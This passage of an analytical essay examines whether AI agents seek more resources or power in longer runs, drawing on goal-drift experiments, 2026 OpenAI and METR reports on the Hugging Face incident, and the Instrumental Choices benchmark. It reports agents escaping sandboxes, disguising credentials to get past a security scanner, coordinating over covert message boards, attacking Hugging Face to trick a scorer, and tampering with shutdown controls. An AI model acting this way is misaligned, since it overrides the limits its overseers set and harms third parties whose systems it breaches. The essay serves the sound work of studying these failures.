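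The limit of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, on each response may also be a problem. If later versions of the model reason for longer before they answer, the limit could cut off more of their plans and make those versions look less instrumental. Alparslan and colleagues don't discuss this among the study's limitations.

Even if the decline is real, the study varied the amount of training, not the length of an episode. A model has almost no use for money or influence when solving a maths problem, so we would expect a low score if a deadline limits what is worth acquiring. Alparslan and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that rewards for correct answers give little direct incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone. They add that the final model may just be less likely to express such reasoning. The result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning makes models more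 power-seeking whatever they train on, but it doesn't show what month-long training episodes would do.

### Longer runs without further training

An agent's behaviour can also change during a run, without further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. They put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund, with each step representing three months.

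In the experiment most relevant to acquisition, the agent had a main goal such as reducing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The experimenters instructed it to make money first, as a means to that goal, and to switch to the main goal once the fund reached a certain size. By then, the agent had more than 95% of the fund in profitable, high-emission shares. The experimenters varied the length of the money-making phase, then watched for ten more steps to see whether the agent sold those shares and bought low-emission ones.

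Each run was compared with one in which the agent pursued its main goal from the start. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable shares in the comparison run but only 60% after the money-making phase, its drift score for purchases was 0.2. A second score measured how many of the old shares it failed to sell.

All four models drifted more after a longer money-making phase, though by very different amounts. Ten steps always remained after this phase, so a longer horizon can't explain the drift. A perfect planner would have had the same reason to switch however long it had spent making money. Arike and colleagues found evidence that the agents became more likely to copy earlier patterns as the record of their past actions grew.

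In the growth model, an agent that drifts could miss the switch from growth to production and keep acquiring things it no longer has time to use. On long tasks, it could then acquire more than an optimal plan requires, because acquisition began as a means to the goal and became a habit.

The experiments didn't show a general tendency to drift towards profit. In a separate test, the fund's staff and investors urged the agent to adopt a different goal but never ordered it to. Agents whose goal was profit drifted further towards cutting emissions (scores from 0.51 to 0.93) than agents with the opposite goal drifted towards profit (0.25 to 0.37). Stating the original goal more firmly greatly reduced drift in both directions. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its original goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Current models are much more capable,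 so these scores may not apply to them.

Failures in long runs can also be inconsistent from one run to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats across attempts, as when it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, while variance is the part that differs between attempts. The paper links high bias to a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and high variance to something more like an industrial accident.

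Suppose an agent should use no extra servers, and experimenters run it five times. If it acquires 10 servers every time, all of its error is bias. If it acquires none in four runs and 50 in the fifth, the average is still 10, but 80% of the error is variance. The second pattern is weaker evidence of a stable incentive, although the run with 50 servers could do more damage than any of the others.

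In a simplified test environment, *The Hot Mess of AI* found that variance came to account for most of the error as models got larger. If the same is true of long tasks, the failures of more capable agents may look more like accidents than like the steady pursuit of power.

### An experiment with several deadlines

None of these experiments gives the same model the same task with different deadlines and measures how many resources it acquires. An experiment could fill this gap by using a simulated business that follows the growth model, with resources growing at 10% an hour. Getting some of the extra resources would require a step the owner hadn't authorised. Experimenters would train copies of one model with deadlines of 10, 20 and 40 hours, keeping the total amount of training the same.

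Experiments that vary the length of a run would need to measure how much power an agent acquires per step, because a longer run gives the agent more chances to do anything. If an agent has a 5% chance of opening an unauthorised account at each step, it will do so at least once in 40% of 10-step runs and more than 99% of 100-step runs, even though its behaviour at each step is the same.

They would also need to record how much time was left at each step. Different causes of acquisition would leave different patterns:

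| Cause of acquisition | First hours of the run | Last 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit before the deadline | Only if the deadline is more than 10 hours away | None |
| Habit formed during the run | No clear effect of the deadline | Continues, especially after long growth |
| Beyond-episode goal | Under every deadline | Continues |
| Inconsistent errors | Differs between repeated runs | Differs between repeated runs |

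An agent that keeps acquiring accounts and servers in the last 10 hours could be acting from habit or pursuing a goal that extends beyond the episode. To distinguish the two, experimenters could tell some agents that all accounts and servers will disappear at the deadline. An agent that wanted them for later would then have no reason to keep acquiring them, while an agent acting from habit might continue.

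The study of web agents suggests another comparison. Experimenters could test each trained copy under all three deadlines, including the two it didn't train on. If a copy from the 40-hour group still spent its first hours growing in a 10-hour test, it would be following what it learned in training instead of responding to the time available.

Measuring rare behaviour would require many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of runs with an unauthorised step, experimenters would need about 80 runs for each deadline. Simulated time makes this practical. Arike and colleagues, for example, covered more than seven years of trading in 30 steps. But an agent that spends 30 steps on seven simulated years might behave differently from one that takes thousands of steps in a real month, so experimenters would have to vary the number of steps and the length of time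 covered separately.

A fixed target would be the hardest test of the idea that agents respond to incentives. With the earlier target of 30 units, acquisition should fall as the deadline moves from 25 hours to 40. If acquisition rose instead, the cause would have to be something other than the reward available before the deadline, such as persistence, drift or a goal that extends beyond the episode.

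## What AI agents have acquired during long tasks

Nobody has yet published such an experiment, but in 2026 OpenAI and outside investigators described several cases in which agents gained access that nobody had given them. These cases are harder to interpret than an experiment would be, because the agents differed in their models, tasks and instructions as well as in how long they worked.

### A model built for long tasks

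OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI tried it out internally, then paused access when the model took unwanted actions that existing tests hadn't caught.

In one test, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. To do so, it spent an hour finding a way out of its *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models gave up on posting when they met the same barrier.

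The model gained access to an outside website and used it immediately. A ten-minute limit would have prevented this, which fits the view that deadlines limit what an agent acquires. But OpenAI attributes the difference between this model and earlier ones to persistence and doesn't suggest that the earlier ones had less time.

In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem but their solutions were private. It tried to get the solutions from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a login credential to get past the scanner. Both times, the model acquired access to finish its current task.

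OpenAI replayed some of the model's earlier tasks to test new safeguards, which missed a few minor incidents. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines. It also tried, without good reason, to get into other employees' machines, but failed. This kind of extra access is hard to explain by any benefit it could bring before a deadline.

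### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*, as proof. From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks in separate sandboxes, without the safeguards it uses in its products. Some agents had large enough budgets to run for days.

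Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to exchange messages and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

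OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what the agents gained:

- access to the public internet, and administrator control of an internal OpenAI server that supplied software to the agents
- login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and later some belonging to the company
- the ability to run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, with administrator-level access to part of its computing infrastructure
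- four private code repositories and some private data
- the use of accounts and computing space belonging to customers of other services

The agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

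Some agents also gained influence over others. The agent that had started the main message board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The newcomer then directed hundreds of agents, and METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

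All of this counts as acquisition because the agents had not received any of it for their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of those tasks.

### Why the agents attacked

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions.

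METR's investigation led to a different main explanation, which is that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and many of them had tasks in which that flaw couldn't lead to the flag.

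METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
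| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these classifications in detail. It warns that the AI agents it used for analysis made errors and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

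Two thirds of the agents sought infrastructure or credentials that could serve many purposes, which is close to power in Turner's sense. METR adds that agents often attacked in search of something useful, without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. This behavior fits a general tendency to gather options better than it fits a careful calculation of reward.

The agents also feared a check in the scorer that OpenAI hadn't set up. Those that had already worked out their flags could have got full marks by submitting them. They had no real incentive to attack Hugging Face, but their mistaken fear of the check made the attack seem worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent could make the same kind of mistake.

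### Agents with little time left

Near the end of their runs, some agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved like episodic agents, considering only their own tasks. One prepared to interfere with the scoring of its task but dropped the plan minutes before submitting. It reasoned that the interference would help in less than 5% of cases and carried perhaps a 20% risk of failure.

Some agents with long budgets recruited other agents to run risky experiments, some of which could end a run immediately. The recruits were nearly out of time. Several of them set up programs that would report on the scorer after their runs had finished. The reports could help only the agents still running, and some recruits noted this in their reasoning. One agent agreed to end its run early despite a very large remaining budget, because it thought its chance of success was already close to zero.

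An agent with a low chance of success would lose little by making a sacrifice, but that doesn't explain why it would make one. The agents may have placed some value on other agents' success, or on a joint project that would outlast their own runs. Another possible reason is habit. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and later found that in rare cases they had also learned during training to use improvised channels.

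Cooperation of this kind makes deadlines less effective. Suppose gaining some useful access takes three days and each agent has only two, so no agent can finish alone. If the first agent passes its notes to a second, the second can finish in one day and use the access for another. Two-day deadlines then don't prevent a three-day project, provided that agents are willing to work for a benefit they won't receive.

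What earlier agents leave behind can have the same effect, even if the agents aren't willing to cooperate. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the internal server. The next day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Leftovers like these let later agents obtain the same access in much less time.

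METR notes that people have also reported improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents.

### The Instrumental Choices benchmark

Incident reports focus on runs that went wrong, so they give little evidence of how often agents behave this way. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured the frequency directly in *Instrumental Choices*. They gave ten models seven tasks that resemble ordinary computer work, each with an official way to finish it and a shortcut.

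In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget is too small. The agent is allowed to reduce the service's costs or ask for an extension, but it can also take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, it can submit work through an account with higher privileges or tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine.

Each task has eight versions, which differ in their rules, monitoring, stakes and other conditions. Every model tried each version three times, giving 168 samples per model and 1,680 in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 samples, or 5.1%.

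Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 66.3% of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three tasks accounted for 84.9% of the cases. The budget task is the clearest example of acquisition among them. The other two involved overriding maintenance controls and keeping a machine running.

The remaining four tasks produced only 13 cases in 960 samples. One of them let agents leave hidden notes for their own future sessions, so the low total means the models rarely took the shortcut that most resembles preparing for a later episode.

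The experimenters measured the effect of each change by comparing pairs of versions.

| Change to the task | Effect on how often models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Block the official route | +15.7 percentage points |
| Permit the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Make the rules vague | +4.8 points |
| Describe success as critical | no change |
| Add an existential threat to the critical version | −0.5 points |
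| Make a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 points |

The last row is the most direct test of an instrumental incentive. The models took the shortcut in about 8% of samples when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. They had permission to use it in both versions, so the rules can't explain the difference. We would expect this result if models take shortcuts for what they can gain from them, although the benchmark doesn't reveal the models' goals.

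Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 in 210 samples to 37. The experimenters read all 86 cases and confirmed that 83 were shortcuts aimed at completing the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the official route first. In one version of the budget task with the official route blocked, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported that the budget was still short and left the task unfinished.

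When the experimenters repeated the blocked versions of three tasks with the two Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 samples. Simple instructions reduced this to 4 of 18, whether they reminded the models of the policy, stated the limits in the prompt, or gave the models an approved way to report that they were stuck.

All seven tasks are short, so the results can't show whether the incentive to seek power grows with the length of an episode. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues list longer time horizons as future work. The results do show that an obstacle can lead to acquisition even when an agent has little time.

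### Four explanations for more acquisition in longer runs

OpenAI found that agents in the ExploitGym tests were more likely to join the message board when they could work for longer. This may be because a longer horizon makes acquisition more worthwhile, but at least three other causes would produce the same pattern.

Longer runs give an agent more chances to make an unauthorised acquisition. If the chance is a constant 0.1% at each step, at least one will occur in 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. OpenAI similarly says that persistence gives its long-running model more opportunities for unwanted actions.

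An agent that can't finish its task in the approved way may look for an unapproved one. Longer runs contain more obstacles, partly because an agent that gets stuck keeps working, while one that succeeds can stop.

Developers give the longest tasks to more capable models, which can handle them and are also better at finding and using extra access.

*Later benefit.* A longer episode gives the agent more time to use what it acquires, as in the models of deadlines. This is the only one of the four in which the longer horizon itself strengthens the incentive.

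The explanations differ in what they predict about the rate of acquisition per step, its timing and the use of the gains.

| Explanation | Rate per step | Timing within the run | Use of the gains before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chances | Same in short and long runs | Spread evenly | Gains made late often go unused |
| Obstacles | Low until the agent gets stuck, then higher | Soon after a failure | Immediate, to get past the obstacle |
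| More capable models | Differs between models, but not with the length of one model's runs | No particular pattern | More often successful with better models |
| Later benefit | Higher in longer runs of the same model on the same task | Early, with none near the end | Planned for the time that remains |

Obstacles can also produce a higher rate of acquisition per step in longer runs, so a higher rate does not by itself confirm the last explanation. Suppose 22% of tasks are impossible. Agents given possible tasks finish in 100 steps and acquire nothing, while agents given impossible tasks continue until their budget runs out, with a 0.1% chance of acquisition at each step.

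The average rate over all the agents' steps is 0.022% with a budget of 100 steps and 0.074% with a budget of 1,000. The rate more than triples because stuck agents take most of the steps under the larger budget, even though no agent's behaviour depends on how much time it has left. To detect an incentive that grows with episode length, investigators would have to compare agents that are equally stuck.

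### What the records can test

The evidence is strongest for the effect of obstacles. OpenAI reports that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Together with the effect of blocking the official route in Instrumental Choices, this makes it very likely that obstacles lead agents to acquire things.

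The order of events also fits. The agent that started the main message board first asked for help there seven hours after it learned how to leave messages, once it had concluded that its task was impossible. In May, before the incident, an agent in training tried to gain internet access because its spreadsheet task relied on online files it couldn't open.

Participation in the attack among agents on the message board rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours on 11 July, after one agent demonstrated a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. An even, independent chance of joining at each step can't explain this rise. Most of the 700 participants joined an attack that a few agents had made possible, so they are not 700 independent examples of an agent deciding to attack.

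Chance may still explain the first discoveries. If a single run has a 0.01% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 20,000 runs finds one is 86%. When agents can share what they find, running many at once has much the same effect as running one for a very long time.

The records provide less evidence about capability. The persistent research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, but neither report gives the number of agents launched on each model, so the reports don't show which model was more likely to take part. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that any difference in likelihood came from training in persistence and collaboration. Instrumental Choices also gives no sign that capability alone makes a model take shortcuts, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none.

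The agents' reasoning offers some evidence that they sought power because they expected to benefit from it later. Several agents mentioned a large remaining budget as a reason to do exploratory work or take over a project, and the agent that directed hundreds of others had an especially large budget. However, these are selected examples, and METR didn't measure whether agents with more time left acquired more.

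OpenAI's comparison of token budgets comes closest to such a measurement. Participation in the message board rose with the number of tokens an agent could use for reasoning. But participation was measured per run, so it would rise in longer runs even if the chance of joining at each step stayed constant. Joining a message board is also only a first step towards acquisition.

The timing of acquisition could distinguish between the explanations, but this incident is a poor test. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. If so, the agents didn't know they were in their last hours, and their actions then can't show how they behave as a deadline approaches.

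The sudden stop also makes it hard to tell whether the agents would have used what they gained. They found little at Hugging Face that helped them trick the scorer, and many of them probably never got to submit. In the cases with OpenAI's long-running model, and in most cases in Instrumental Choices, the agents immediately tried to use what they gained to complete the current task. This fits the obstacle explanation better than the idea that they planned to build up resources and use them later.

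Agents may also acquire more during long tasks because they forget their instructions. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better kept their behaviour acceptable for longer. An agent that forgets its limits should acquire more as a run goes on, even near the end, when an agent that plans around its deadline would stop acquiring.

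The other explanation is that training rewarded acquisition. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but its tools could not set the time. It took full control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI's review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents in July may have been repeating what had worked in training, regardless of how much budget they had left.

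OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the rate per step fell from 0.1% to 0.001%, the chance of at least one acquisition in 1,000 steps would drop from 63% to 1%, but in a run of 100,000 steps it would again be 63%. Better instructions can therefore offset the added risk of longer runs only up to a point, and that risk grows even if a run's length has no effect on the agent's incentives.

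OpenAI may already have the data for a better test, because it gave agents a range of budgets on the same benchmark. Investigators could compare agents that had an hour left with agents that had days left, choosing ones that ran on the same model, were stuck on the same impossible task and had worked for the same time. If the agents with days left acquired more in the following hour, the number of steps, the obstacle and the model's ability could not explain the difference. Investigators would have to leave out agents that had already joined the message board, since those often acted on other agents' plans and deadlines.
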